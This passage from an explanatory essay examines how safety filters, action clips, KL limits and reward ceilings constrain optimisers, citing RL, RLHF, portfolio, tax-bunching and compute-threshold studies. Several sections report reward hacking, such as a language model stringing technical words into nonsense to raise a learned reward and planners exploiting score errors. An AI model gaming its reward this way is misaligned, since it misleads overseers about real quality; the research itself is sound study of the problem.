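Poor performance without the filter doesn't imply that the filter limits performance when it is on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't reduce long-run performance. The theorem applies to a perfect filter, which always executes a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. As before, an action is safe only if the system can still avoid failure afterwards.

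The proof first shows that the best score with a perfect filter equals the best score of any safe policy. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so each one scores the same with the filter as without it. Everything the system does through the filter is safe, so no filtered policy can score higher than the best safe policy. A policy within ε of the best filtered score is therefore also within ε of the best safe score, as long as it runs through the same filter.

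A clip meets this definition if keeping the output in range is the only safety requirement. The theorem gives no guarantee if someone removes the filter, so it is consistent with the drone results. It also does not cover filters that block some safe actions.

Another assumption is that the learning algorithm converges. Oh and colleagues show that an algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this kind will also converge with the filter in place. Algorithms based on large neural networks usually lack such a guarantee, and the flat critic is one way they can get stuck. In their own tests on standard simulated tasks, Oh and colleagues found no safety violations during training, and the final policies performed as well as or better than unfiltered ones.

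*FAITH* applies the theorem to a neural network filter. The policy trains through the filter on the task reward alone, with no penalty on the gap. In one test, an object moves along a line and must stay between −1 and 1, although the reward is highest at −2 and 2. The policy trained through the filter stayed within the limits in every run that started from a state where this was possible. Its return was −220.6, close to the −219.4 of the best controller the researchers could calculate. Without training through the filter, the return fell to −230.5 and the share of safe runs fell to 97.5%. In a simulated driving task, the same change cut the return from 19.2 to 9.0.

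*FAITH* also reports versions trained with a weaker filter, made by lowering the weight on safety in the filter's training. When this weight was cut to a quarter, the object left the allowed range in almost every run, and the return rose to −208. Training through a strong filter had therefore produced safe behaviour without making the reward favour it. *FAITH* does not test the trained policy without the filter, so the policy's raw outputs could still be unsafe wherever the filter corrects them.

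### When somebody moves the limit

Clipping alone therefore doesn't determine whether a controller still requests more than the limit allows. Random exploration can push the policy's mean action past the limit, and the mean can stay there if the critic's value estimates are flat in that region. A penalty on the gap between the requested and clipped actions can bring the mean back, but the penalty is based only on the limit used during training.

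Suppose the designers of the notification app raise the cap from 5 to 7. If they don't retrain the policy, the effect depends on the raw outputs that the old cap was clipping. A policy with a mean of 6.6 immediately sends more notifications, while one with a mean of 4.5 changes little. If they retrain it, a penalty on the gap no longer applies to raw outputs between 5 and 7. Both policies then move up towards the new cap, because each extra notification still brings six clicks.

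This complicates the test of moving a limit to see whether behaviour follows. An engineer who loosens a clip and sees no immediate change may conclude that the incentive has gone, when the policy has only learned to stop at the old limit. To test the incentive, the engineer has to let the policy keep learning under the new limit.

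## Experiments on proxy exploitation inside limits

Researchers have studied what an optimiser does with the outputs a limit still allows, which moving the limit does not show. In some experiments, they trained proxies on people's judgements of simulated robots, whose true reward the simulator computes. In others, they trained proxies on the ratings of a larger model that stands in for people.

### Clipped plans and a learned score

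Bakshi and Bose tested a planner, which searches for a good action at every step instead of learning a fixed rule. The search has four stages:

1. A policy that imitates recorded behaviour proposes its next 20 actions.
2. The planner makes 256 copies of this plan, adds random noise to each and clips every action to the allowed range.
3. It simulates each clipped plan and adds up the learned score over the 20 steps.
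4. It averages the plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and executes the first action of the average.

An average of allowed actions is within the allowed range, so no executed action breaks a limit. The planner scores plans after clipping, which avoids the problems with raw outputs. Because the planner simulates plans exactly, comparing it with one that uses the true reward shows how much of any loss comes from the learned score.

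A plan's weight is proportional to e raised to the power score/λ, where λ is the *temperature*. A lower λ means stronger optimisation here, unlike in Goldilocks' Law, where λ stood for the strength of optimisation. At λ = 3, a plan that scores one point more than another gets 1.4 times its weight. At λ = 0.01, it gets e¹⁰⁰ times the weight, so the planner in effect executes the top-scoring plan.

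Two tasks used simulated walkers, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Their scores came from crowd workers' judgements of 2,000 pairs of recorded movements. In the other tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer or slide a plate. For these, a noisy simulated teacher compared 500 pairs, and one researcher compared 300 pairs of drawer clips without knowing which had the higher true return. The table gives average true returns over 10 or 20 runs.

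| Task and labels | Imitating policy alone | Learned score, λ = 3 | Learned score, λ = 0.01 | True reward, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With the human labels, the gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs and the hard search in none. Hopper is weaker evidence, because hard search lowered the return even with the true reward, from 575 to 396. The hopper often fell over before the episode ended, and planning 20 steps ahead was not enough to predict this. In the other four rows, hard search did well with the true reward and badly with the learned one.

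In recorded episodes with the synthetic labels, the arm moved to a corner of its workspace that the labelled data did not cover, and stayed there because the learned score was high. With the human labels, it pulled about 10 centimetres short of the drawer handle. Every movement was allowed, but a clip restricts each action separately, so a series of allowed actions can still lead to a place where the proxy is wrong.

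The learned score of the executed episode also changed differently in the two failures. In the first, it rose sharply as the true return fell, which fits extremal failure. In the second, it fell along with the true return, because plans that had looked good lost their value once the planner re-planned at the next step. The same happened with the plate. Strictly speaking, only the first failure exploited the proxy, since the second did not raise it. Bakshi and Bose present these two patterns as their interpretation, not as proven mechanisms.

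The experiments varied the planning horizon, the noise and the temperature, but not the action limits. They therefore show that exploitation can still occur under a clip, but not how much a tighter clip would reduce it. Tighter limits would slow the arm, though it could probably still reach the same corner in more steps.

### Accurate labels and bad plans

Hard search did the most damage when it used the score trained on human labels, even though those labels were the most accurate in the study. They agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the labeller could decide, and the score trained on them ordered 97% of held-out pairs correctly.

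The problem seems to come from 55 pairs that the labeller marked as too close to call. Bakshi and Bose retrained the score on variations of the same 300 pairs. When they ordered every pair by true return, or dropped 55 pairs at random, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the pairs the labeller had decided, all in the correct order, the drawer never opened. A planner compares many similar plans, so it depends on the kind of close comparison that those 55 pairs would have provided.

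Ordinary accuracy tests miss this because they use recorded behaviour instead of the planner's own proposals. The score trained on 500 synthetic drawer labels ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its correlation with the true return among the planner's proposals was 0.07. A score trained on camera images did about as well on held-out pairs, but hard search with it opened the drawer in one of 10 runs.

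More labels helped in some cases. With 2,000 synthetic labels, harder search raised the drawer's true return from 899 to 948 but lowered the plate's from 977 to 319. Taking half of the 500 drawer labels from episodes the planner had produced also helped, raising hard search's score from 504 to 834.

### How far to trust the score

If the designers know roughly how wrong the score can be, they can calculate how hard the planner may safely search. Bakshi and Bose define w as a plan's weight divided by the weight it would have if all plans were weighted equally, and s as the root mean square of w − 1 over all plans. Then s is 0 if all plans have equal weight, and about 16 if the best of 256 plans has all the weight.

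Let σ be the standard deviation of the score's error across the proposed plans. An error that is the same for every plan does not matter, because it changes no weights. The gap between the scored gain and the true gain is the average of (w − 1) times each plan's error, measured from the mean error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average cannot exceed σs. The planner can therefore guarantee a true gain of

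scored gain − σs.

They prove that the *χ² rule* maximises this guarantee. The rule gives a plan with score J a weight proportional to max(0, J − c), so plans that score below c get no weight, and above c the weight rises linearly instead of exponentially. The designers pick the temperature at which λs = σ.

Suppose there are four plans, which score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the error has a standard deviation of 1.

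| Rule | Share of weight on each plan | Scored gain | s | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| χ² rule | 0, 13%, 33%, 54% | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Best plan only | 0, 0, 0, 100% | 1.50 | 1.73 | −0.23 |

The scores have a standard deviation of 1.12. If σ were that large, no weighting could guarantee a gain, and the planner should not search at all. Hard search also becomes riskier with more samples. The best of 256 normally distributed scores is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, but s is about 16, so an error with only a fifth of the scores' standard deviation is enough to remove the guarantee.

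To estimate σ, a person ranks the two proposals in each of 100 pairs from the planner, and the designers count the share of pairs that the learned score puts in the same order. If the scores and the person's valuations both follow a normal distribution, their correlation ρ is sin(π × (share − ½)), and σ is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − ρ²). A share of 75% gives a correlation of 0.71. If the share is 50% or less, the planner does not search.

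When Bakshi and Bose ranked the pairs by true return, this rule succeeded in every run on the drawer and the plate, and kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's return. With the human-trained score, every calibration led the planner not to search. The rule's safety on the arm therefore came mostly from not optimising, and the imitating policy alone did better. The rule did slightly better than that policy on Hopper (539 against 502) and worse on HalfCheetah (357 against 412).

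A robot in use has no true return to rank by, so a person must make the comparisons. When the researcher who had supplied the labels for the drawer's score also did the ranking, the planner relied too heavily on the score and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. That researcher had called about 70% of the pairs ties. The remaining pairs were probably the easy ones, so they overstated how well the score agreed with the ranking. Correcting for ties restored all 10 successes, as did using the other researcher's ranking, which left the planner barely searching.

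Search did not always do harm. In a task where the arm opens a window, hard search raised the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of labels. Random noise did little harm in this task, and the learned score was good enough to pick out better plans. Bakshi and Bose list this task, a button-pressing task and two tasks with a simulated hand as "null or limit cases".

### Why an optimiser uses up a KL limit

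Within each task, the true return roughly followed a single curve when plotted against the square root of the KL divergence between the planner's weights and equal weights. On the two walkers, it rose at first and peaked at a KL divergence of about 1.4 on one and 1.0 on the other. On the drawer and plate tasks, with 500 synthetic labels, it fell from the start, and on the window task it rose throughout. A designer who knew the curve could cap the KL divergence at its value at the peak. People who train language models must similarly choose how far a model may move from its reference model.

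An optimiser under such a limit uses all of it, unless it can put all the probability on the top-scoring outputs without reaching the limit. Suppose its distribution were below the limit and the reference model could produce an output that scored above the current average. Moving a very small amount of probability to that output would raise the expected score and keep the KL divergence within the limit, so the original distribution could not have been the optimum. If the reference model gives 1,000 plans equal probability and a single plan scores best, putting all the probability on that plan requires a KL divergence of ln 1000, or about 6.9, so the optimiser would use all of any lower limit.

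The optimal distribution under the KL limit multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(score/λ), as the planner's weights do, with λ set so that the distribution just meets the limit. Bakshi and Bose derive how this distribution changes as 1/λ increases. The expected proxy score rises at a rate equal to the proxy's variance, the expected true value changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy, and the KL divergence rises at 1/λ times the proxy's variance. The expected proxy score therefore rises by λ per unit of KL divergence, so the temperature λ is the KL limit's shadow price.

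The change in true value per unit of loosening is the second rate divided by the third, which equals λ × covariance/variance. This change has the same sign as the correlation between the proxy and the true value among the outputs the optimiser currently favours. The table uses the same 1,000 plans as before, of which 100 are useful and one is a loophole with a proxy score of 3 and a true value of −5.

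| KL limit | Expected proxy score | Proxy gain per unit of KL | Expected true value | True gain per unit of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.17 | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 1.0 | 0.14 | −0.21 |
| 1.20 | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.63 | −0.82 |
| 4.77 | 2.39 | 0.33 | −3.50 | −0.76 |

The best limit lies between the first two rows. The proxy columns don't show where, because the proxy keeps rising and its shadow price falls smoothly. If designers set the limit at 1.20 instead of 0.10, the optimiser would move all the extra distance and the true value would be negative.

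### Errors with heavy tails

A KL limit is also weak against reward errors that are extremely large on extremely rare outputs. The title of *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states that KL regularisation does not mitigate heavy-tailed errors in a reward.

Suppose a proxy consists entirely of error, and the chance that an output from the reference model scores above t is 1/t³. The optimiser moves probability to the outputs above t, whose average score is 1.5t, until it reaches its limit. The table compares a limit of 0.1 on the KL divergence with a limit of 0.1 on the χ² divergence, which is the square of s.

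| t | Chance under the reference model | Chance under the KL limit | Proxy gain | Proxy gain under the χ² limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1.2% | 1.8 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.5% | 70 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.3% | 4,300 | 0.0005 |

The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely an output becomes, so the optimiser can raise the proxy arbitrarily high by choosing rarer outputs. The χ² divergence grows with the square of the probability moved, divided by the original probability, so moving probability to the rarest outputs increases the divergence too much to be worthwhile. The planner's inequality gives the general reason. If σ is finite, error can add at most σs to the scored gain, whatever the shape of the error's tail.

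In this example the KL limit prevents most of the harm, because at least 98% of the outputs still come from the reference model's usual range. But the optimiser uses its whole allowance to exploit errors, so the true value does not improve. If the rare outputs were very harmful, they could matter even at 0.3% of the total. The result also depends on errors having no upper bound, whereas a planner that chooses among 256 samples can do no worse than the worst of them.

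### Ceilings on the score

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested reward ceilings on Gemma2-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters. They trained it against a learned reward model and lowered every score above the ceiling to the ceiling. To estimate the true objective, they used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge how often the trained model's answers were better than those it gave before this training.

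Lower ceilings reduced exploitation, with the win rate falling less and the proxy reward ending lower. A KL penalty ten times as strong had a similar effect. Fu and colleagues also converted the proxy's scores into a predicted chance of beating a reference answer. This prediction tracked the judged win rate up to about 0.8. Above that, the win rate fell as the prediction rose, so a ceiling near 0.8 removes the part of the scale that no longer measures quality.

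An exploit that reaches the ceiling still gets the maximum score. In one of their examples, a user asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, and a model trained without a ceiling strung technical words together into nonsense. Suppose such an answer scores 7 and a good answer 4.5. Under a ceiling of 5, the nonsense scores 5 and beats the good answer by 0.5 instead of 2.5. Under a ceiling of 4, both score 4, so the model no longer has an incentive to produce one over the other.

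A KL penalty can then decide between them. Suppose the reference model gives mediocre answers 90% of the time, good ones 9.99% and nonsense 0.01%, and the penalty has a weight of 0.25. The best policy multiplies each of these shares by e^(score/0.25) and rescales them:

| Ceiling | Mediocre | Good | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 4.3% | 95.6% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 97.1% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 14.2% | 85.8% | 0.1% |
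| 3 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% |

A maximiser under a ceiling of 5 would produce only nonsense without the penalty, but adding the penalty almost eliminates nonsense, because a gain of 0.5 is too small to offset the penalty for such unlikely answers. A ceiling of 3 removes the exploit, but also all the benefit of training. As with the capped goal in the notification app, the ceiling of 5 reduces the incentive to exploit the proxy, and something else, here the penalty, has to outweigh the incentive that remains.

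Fu and colleagues compared several other ways of restricting the score. The win rates below were measured on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of test questions, after one pass through the training data. They are adjusted for the length of the answers, and 50% means no change from the starting model.

| Score used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original proxy score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
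| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the gap to a reference answer's score | 70.8% |

The clip in the second row probably failed because answers that exploited the proxy raised the average score, and the ceiling rose with it. The answers also grew to more than three times their original length, despite a length penalty in training.

The sigmoid in the last row is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1. Reward rises at a rate of 0.25 per point of proxy score when an answer scores the same as the reference answer, but at only 0.05 when it scores three points higher. The incentive to raise the proxy score never disappears, but the penalties soon outweigh it.

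Two other effects may explain part of this success. First, squeezing scores into the range 0 to 1 makes a fixed KL penalty relatively stronger. Fu and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the sigmoid with a stronger KL penalty that led to a similar proxy reward, and the sigmoid had the higher win rate. Second, large scores can destabilise the critic. In some runs without a ceiling, the proxy reward eventually collapsed, which a successful exploit would not cause.

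The sigmoid did not improve the best model. The best checkpoints from each training run had a win rate of 70.5% with the original score and 69.4% with the sigmoid. But the sigmoid kept the model near its peak for longer, which matters when designers cannot see the true objective well enough to stop training in time. It did not always prevent the decline. With Llama3.1-8B and a training algorithm that has no critic, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with the original score, and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. With Qwen3-4B and the same algorithm, there was no lasting exploitation, and the original score did slightly better, with a win rate of 84% against 81%.

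### Limits on the average score

Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) had proposed a different limit on the score. They ran experiments to find each reward model's *proxy point*, the level beyond which a higher score no longer corresponds to better answers. Training then had to keep the average score from exceeding that level while also keeping the KL divergence low. They enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier. In such methods, the multiplier rises while the average exceeds the limit and falls otherwise, which changes how strongly the score influences training.

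Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this method again in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They treated a large reward model as the true objective and used its ratings of 30,000 data points to train three smaller proxies. They then trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, against each proxy. The limit kept the proxy reward close to its threshold, but the true reward went on changing, and the multiplier made training less stable.

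Different mixes of outputs can produce the same average proxy score. For the 1,000 plans, an optimiser could average 0.95 by choosing a useful plan 95% of the time and a plan that does nothing otherwise, which gives a true value of 0.95. It could also reach that average by choosing the loophole 32% of the time and doing nothing otherwise, which gives a true value of −1.6. The policy that reaches it with the lowest KL divergence has a true value of −0.63, as the KL table shows. A threshold found in one training run therefore holds in another only if the second run reaches the same score with a similar mix of outputs.

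### Limits that match where the proxy is accurate

Dai and colleagues proposed a limit on the outputs themselves, set by the data used to train the proxy. Their reward model also learns to predict the next token, or piece of a word, in its training data. If the reward model predicts that a token almost never occurs at some point in an answer, training assigns the lowest possible value to choosing that token there. The language model can still produce that token, but learns to avoid it.

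The proxy was more reliable inside this boundary than outside it. The researchers paired answers from training with answers from the starting model and checked whether the proxy and the true reward scored the same answer higher. They agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the answers contained only familiar tokens, about the same rate as on the proxy's ordinary test data, and on 58.1% when the answers contained unfamiliar tokens. Unfamiliar tokens became much more common under ordinary training as exploitation began, but stayed rare under the new method. With the new method, the true reward also rose along with the proxy reward for all three proxies. However, the "true" reward was itself a neural network, and probably more consistent than people are.

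The robot arm's action range had no such connection with the proxy's errors, because the clip applied equally to movements towards the drawer handle and movements towards the unfamiliar corner. A KL limit has a looser connection with them. Close to the reference model, outputs usually resemble those the proxy was trained on, but a move towards unfamiliar answers can have the same KL divergence as a move towards familiar good ones. When Dai and colleagues tried KL penalties of several strengths, the true reward began to fall at distances from the reference model where their own method was still improving it.

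Familiarity is only an approximate guide, though. In the window task, most of the states were outside the labelled data even without search, yet searching harder still helped. With the human drawer labels, part of the problem was that the proxy had not learned to rank similar plans. A more direct test is whether the proxy correctly ranks the outputs the limit still allows. Bakshi and Bose estimated this with 100 comparisons of their planner's own proposals.

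## Field evidence from markets, regulation and aircraft

Outside the laboratory, researchers can count the outputs that pile up at a limit and look for activity that has moved elsewhere. But they often see only what people and machines did with the limit in place, so they have to estimate what would have happened without it, and they can seldom tell what anyone intended.

### Portfolio limits and estimation error

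A minimum-variance optimiser divides money among assets so that the portfolio's value fluctuates as little as possible. It finds the weights w, which add up to one, that minimise the portfolio's estimated variance, w′Sw. S is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each asset's returns vary and how closely each pair moves together. Investors care about future variance, but S is calculated from past returns, so w′Sw is a proxy. A negative weight is a short position, in which the investor borrows a stock and sells it, so they gain if its price falls.

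For 500 stocks, S has 125,250 distinct entries, but five years of monthly returns supply only 30,000 numbers. An optimiser without limits can then find a combination of stocks that would have had no risk over those five years, though it will have some in the future. Richard Michaud called such optimisers "estimation-error maximizers" in 1989, because they put the most money where the estimates are most favourable, which is often where they are most wrong. Investment firms commonly respond by banning short positions and capping each weight, and many of the weights then end up at those limits.

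Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, explain why a ban on short positions can reduce risk even if the best portfolio really does contain some. Suppose stock A has an estimated variance of 1, stock B has one of 4, and their covariance is 1.5. The lowest estimated variance, 0.875, comes from putting 125% of the money in A and −25% in B, since a short position in B offsets some of A's movements. With short positions banned, the lowest-variance portfolio holds only A, and its estimated variance is 1.

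The multiplier on the ban for B is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from the covariance and 1 from B's variance, which makes them 1 and 3, would lead an optimiser with no ban to put everything into A as well. In general, a ban on short positions gives the same portfolio as subtracting λᵢ + λⱼ from the covariance matrix entry for stocks i and j, where λᵢ is the multiplier on stock i. This is a version of the equivalence between a limit and a changed objective. Stocks with positive multipliers tend to have high estimated covariances, and a very high estimate is more likely than a moderate one to be too high. The ban therefore has the same effect as *shrinkage*, a statistical method that pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

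In the example, if B's variance stays at 4, the ban reduces risk when the true covariance is below 1.3. At 0.9, the portfolio with the short position has a variance of 1.25, compared with 1 under the ban. If the original estimate of 1.5 was right, the ban raises the variance from 0.875 to 1.

Upper caps do the opposite, in effect raising the covariances of the stocks that reach them. *A Note on "Risk reduction in large portfolios"*, by Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang, corrected an error in the original proof, which had left out a term that matters when weights have upper caps. The results still hold, because the missing term lowers every entry of the covariance matrix by the same amount, which does not change the best portfolio. The note also proves that, for normally distributed returns, the adjusted matrix satisfies the conditions for the best fit to past data among matrices whose minimum-variance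 portfolio obeys the limits. In this sense, imposing the limits is like estimating the risks while assuming that a sensible portfolio would obey them.

In Jagannathan and Ma's empirical tests, the ordinary estimate of S did as well under a ban on short positions as estimates from factor models, explicit shrinkage or daily data. This is the strongest field evidence that a limit can compensate for a wrong objective. But the limit does not correct the objective. The optimiser still uses the original S, which implies that shorting B would lower the variance, so it would short B as soon as the ban was lifted.

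Later tests suggest that limits help when the estimates are poor but can make portfolios worse when the estimates are better. With a more advanced shrinkage method that also tracks changing correlations, portfolios had less risk when the optimiser could take small short positions, and a limit on total exposure often made them worse.

### How economists measure bunching

Portfolio researchers can rerun an optimiser without its limits because they know its formula. Economists who study taxpayers have no such formula, so they infer the pressure at a threshold from the number of people who stop just short of it. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of threshold. At a *kink*, the slope of a person's budget line changes, as when a higher tax rate applies to each further dollar. At a *notch*, the level of the budget line changes, as when crossing the threshold raises the tax on a person's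 whole income.

To measure bunching, researchers count the taxpayers in narrow bands of income. They fit a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold and extend it through the bands near the threshold to estimate how many people would have been there without it. The bunching is the actual count minus this estimate. Dividing it by the height of the curve gives how far people moved their incomes.

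Economists usually convert this distance into an elasticity, e, the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar. At a kink where the tax rate goes from t₁ to t₂, the people who bunch are those who would otherwise have earned between the threshold and

threshold × ((1 − t₁)/(1 − t₂))ᵉ.

Suppose the rate rises from 0 to 15% at an income of $10,000, and e is 0.2. Everyone who would have earned between $10,000 and about $10,330 then earns $10,000. If each $100 band would normally hold 1,000 people, about 3,300 people bunch at $10,000.

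Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, looked in US tax returns for incomes bunched at kinks, the points where the marginal tax rate changes. He found bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, where the credit stops growing with income, and at the point where people start to owe income tax. He found no evidence of bunching at any other kink, although the rate rose at those too.

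The pile at the tax credit's kink consisted solely of self-employed people. Employers report wages to the tax authority, while the self-employed report their own earnings and can more easily adjust the figure. Saez showed that a simple model of tax evasion could account for the pattern. The pile is therefore evidence that people respond to the threshold, but not that they changed how much they worked, since they may have changed only the earnings they reported.

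### Notches in Pakistan

Notches create much stronger incentives than kinks. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, used the records of every personal income tax filer in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Each tax bracket had its own rate, which applied to all of a person's income. If the rate rises from 5% to 7.5% at 400,000 rupees, somebody who earns 400,000 keeps 380,000, but somebody who earns 405,000 keeps only 374,625. Nobody who understood the schedule and could adjust their income freely would choose to earn between 400,000 and about 410,800, because earning 400,000 would leave them with more money for less work.

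Their model also shows why a small elasticity can produce a large pile. With an elasticity of 0.2, people who would otherwise have earned up to about 449,000 rupees would move down to this notch. At a kink with the same two rates, only those who would have earned up to about 402,100 would move. Someone who looked only at the size of the pile, and ignored the jump, would conclude that people at the notch were far more sensitive to tax.

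Self-employed people bunched sharply below every notch and were scarce above it. Wage earners did the same in smaller numbers. But many people stayed in the ranges where nobody should be. About 90% of the wage earners and 50–80% of the self-employed in those ranges did not respond. Kleven and Waseem attributed this to optimisation frictions, such as inattention and the difficulty of changing one's income. Without these frictions, bunching would have been ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed. After correcting for them, they estimated elasticities of about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed and less for wage earners.

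The frictions affect how to interpret behaviour at any limit in the field. People who had filed tax returns before were less likely to be in the irrational range, so some first-time filers probably did not know how much the threshold was costing them. The incentive to stop at a limit can therefore be strong even when few people cluster there. A strong incentive can also be hard to detect in a policy that learned to stop at an old limit.

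A 2008 reform moved the limits, which most field studies don't get to observe. It let wage earners choose between the old tax schedule and a new one with kinks. For anyone trying to minimise tax, this replaced each notch with two kinks at other incomes. The piles below the old notches disappeared, along with the gaps above them, and the new kinks produced at most small piles that were not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the notches had caused the piles, since a habit of reporting particular incomes would have continued after the notches were gone.

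### Activity that moves elsewhere

Taxpayers in Pakistan could also change the kind of income they reported. Those who got more than half their income from self-employment faced the higher rates for the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem found more people than expected with a self-employment share just below 50%, and fewer than expected above it.

A later reform had larger effects. From the 2009 tax year, Pakistan taxed partnerships at a flat 25%, while sole proprietors kept a graduated schedule. Waseem (2013), in *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment*, found that within three years the number of partnerships reporting taxable income had fallen to 36% of its earlier level. About 55% of the owners of the vanished partnerships then reported income as sole proprietors. The government had wanted partnerships to become companies, but the number of companies reporting taxable income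 hardly changed.

This reform changed a tax rather than a limit, but it shows what can happen when a rule burdens one category but not a close substitute. The government announced the change in June 2010 and applied it to the tax year that had begun the previous July. Most of that year's business was already over, yet the partnerships reported less than half the taxable earnings predicted from the trend among sole proprietors. They could hardly have undone the work of earlier months, so Waseem treats the immediate fall as evasion.

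Even clear bunching does not show what would happen under a different rule. In *Bunching at the Kink*, Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf studied US prescription drug insurance for the elderly, in which patients' share of the cost used to jump once their annual spending reached a certain level. Spending bunched around that level. Several economic models reproduced the bunching about equally well but predicted very different spending under other insurance contracts. Bunching at such a jump can come from a strong response or from an unusually large number of people who would have been there anyway, and a single year's distribution cannot distinguish the two without assumptions about the people.

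### Thresholds on training compute

Some AI laws apply a threshold to *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, roughly the number that 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips could perform in a year at full speed. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023. The federal government has since rescinded the order, but California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same number.

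These thresholds use compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Developers are allowed to exceed them, but above the European one they must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend the thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, and argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take.

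A threshold that triggers duties works more like a tax notch than a clip. A developer will cross it if they expect to gain more from the extra compute than the duties cost, so the cost of the duties is the most they would give up to stay below. An outright ban has no such ceiling, and its shadow price can be as large as the whole value of a bigger model. Developers would therefore be most likely to cluster below a threshold that triggers duties if they would otherwise have gone only slightly above it.

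Developers can also gain capability without using more training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe four ways and estimate what each can save:

| Method | How it works | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training on specially prepared data | About 2% better performance once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute |
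| Model reuse | A new model learns from an existing one | Up to about 10 times less training compute |
| Model expansion | Developers enlarge a trained model instead of starting again | 20–76% less training compute |
| More inference compute | The finished model does more computing for each answer | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more per answer |

By these estimates, a developer could start from an existing model and use 5 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model that would have taken 5 × 10²⁵ to train from scratch. The first figure is half the European threshold, and the second is five times that threshold. The estimates are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

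Heim and Koessler consider the thresholds fairly hard to circumvent. A developer who uses less compute to avoid the duties will generally produce a less capable and therefore less risky model, so there is less reason to impose them. They regard better algorithms as gradual progress in the field, not as evasion. But they cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can increase capability as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. If the threshold doesn't count those improvements, a developer can stay below it without having a weaker model.

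The disagreement is partly about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and developers repeat it many times. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the US order include fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. A recital of the EU Act includes compute used for all methods of improving a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The argument for counting only the main run has weakened since 2024, because developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning after it.

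As of October 2026, no published data show developers clustering just below either threshold. That is weak evidence that they don't, because clustering would be hard to detect. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2024 and none known above 10²⁶. There are more now, but still far too few to fit a smooth curve like those economists fit to a country's tax returns. Many developers also keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations could be estimated at anywhere from 0.45 to 1.8 × 10²⁵, and a cluster just below the threshold would be hard to distinguish from the models above it. Kleven and Waseem used administrative records because errors in survey data tend to hide bunching in the same way.

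The leading developers would have had little reason to stop at 10²⁵ operations anyway. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so a company that stayed at that level would have fallen behind by a factor of ten in about 20 months. Any clustering is more likely among smaller developers.

Even if models clustered just below a threshold, that would not show that developers were trying to avoid the rule. Companies train small models on the outputs of large ones because small models are cheaper to run, and they spend more compute on each answer because the answers get better. They would do both without any law. To show that a threshold had caused the shift towards these practices, researchers would need to see developers' plans from before the rule, or watch what happens when a regulator changes the threshold, as the EU Act allows the Commission to do. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues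 (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend that policymakers be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

### The Gripen accidents

In tax and AI regulation, researchers have to infer the raw output, meaning what people would have done without the limit. In an aircraft, instruments can record both the movements the controls command and the movements the wing and tail surfaces make. Two accidents with the JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, show what can happen when these differ.

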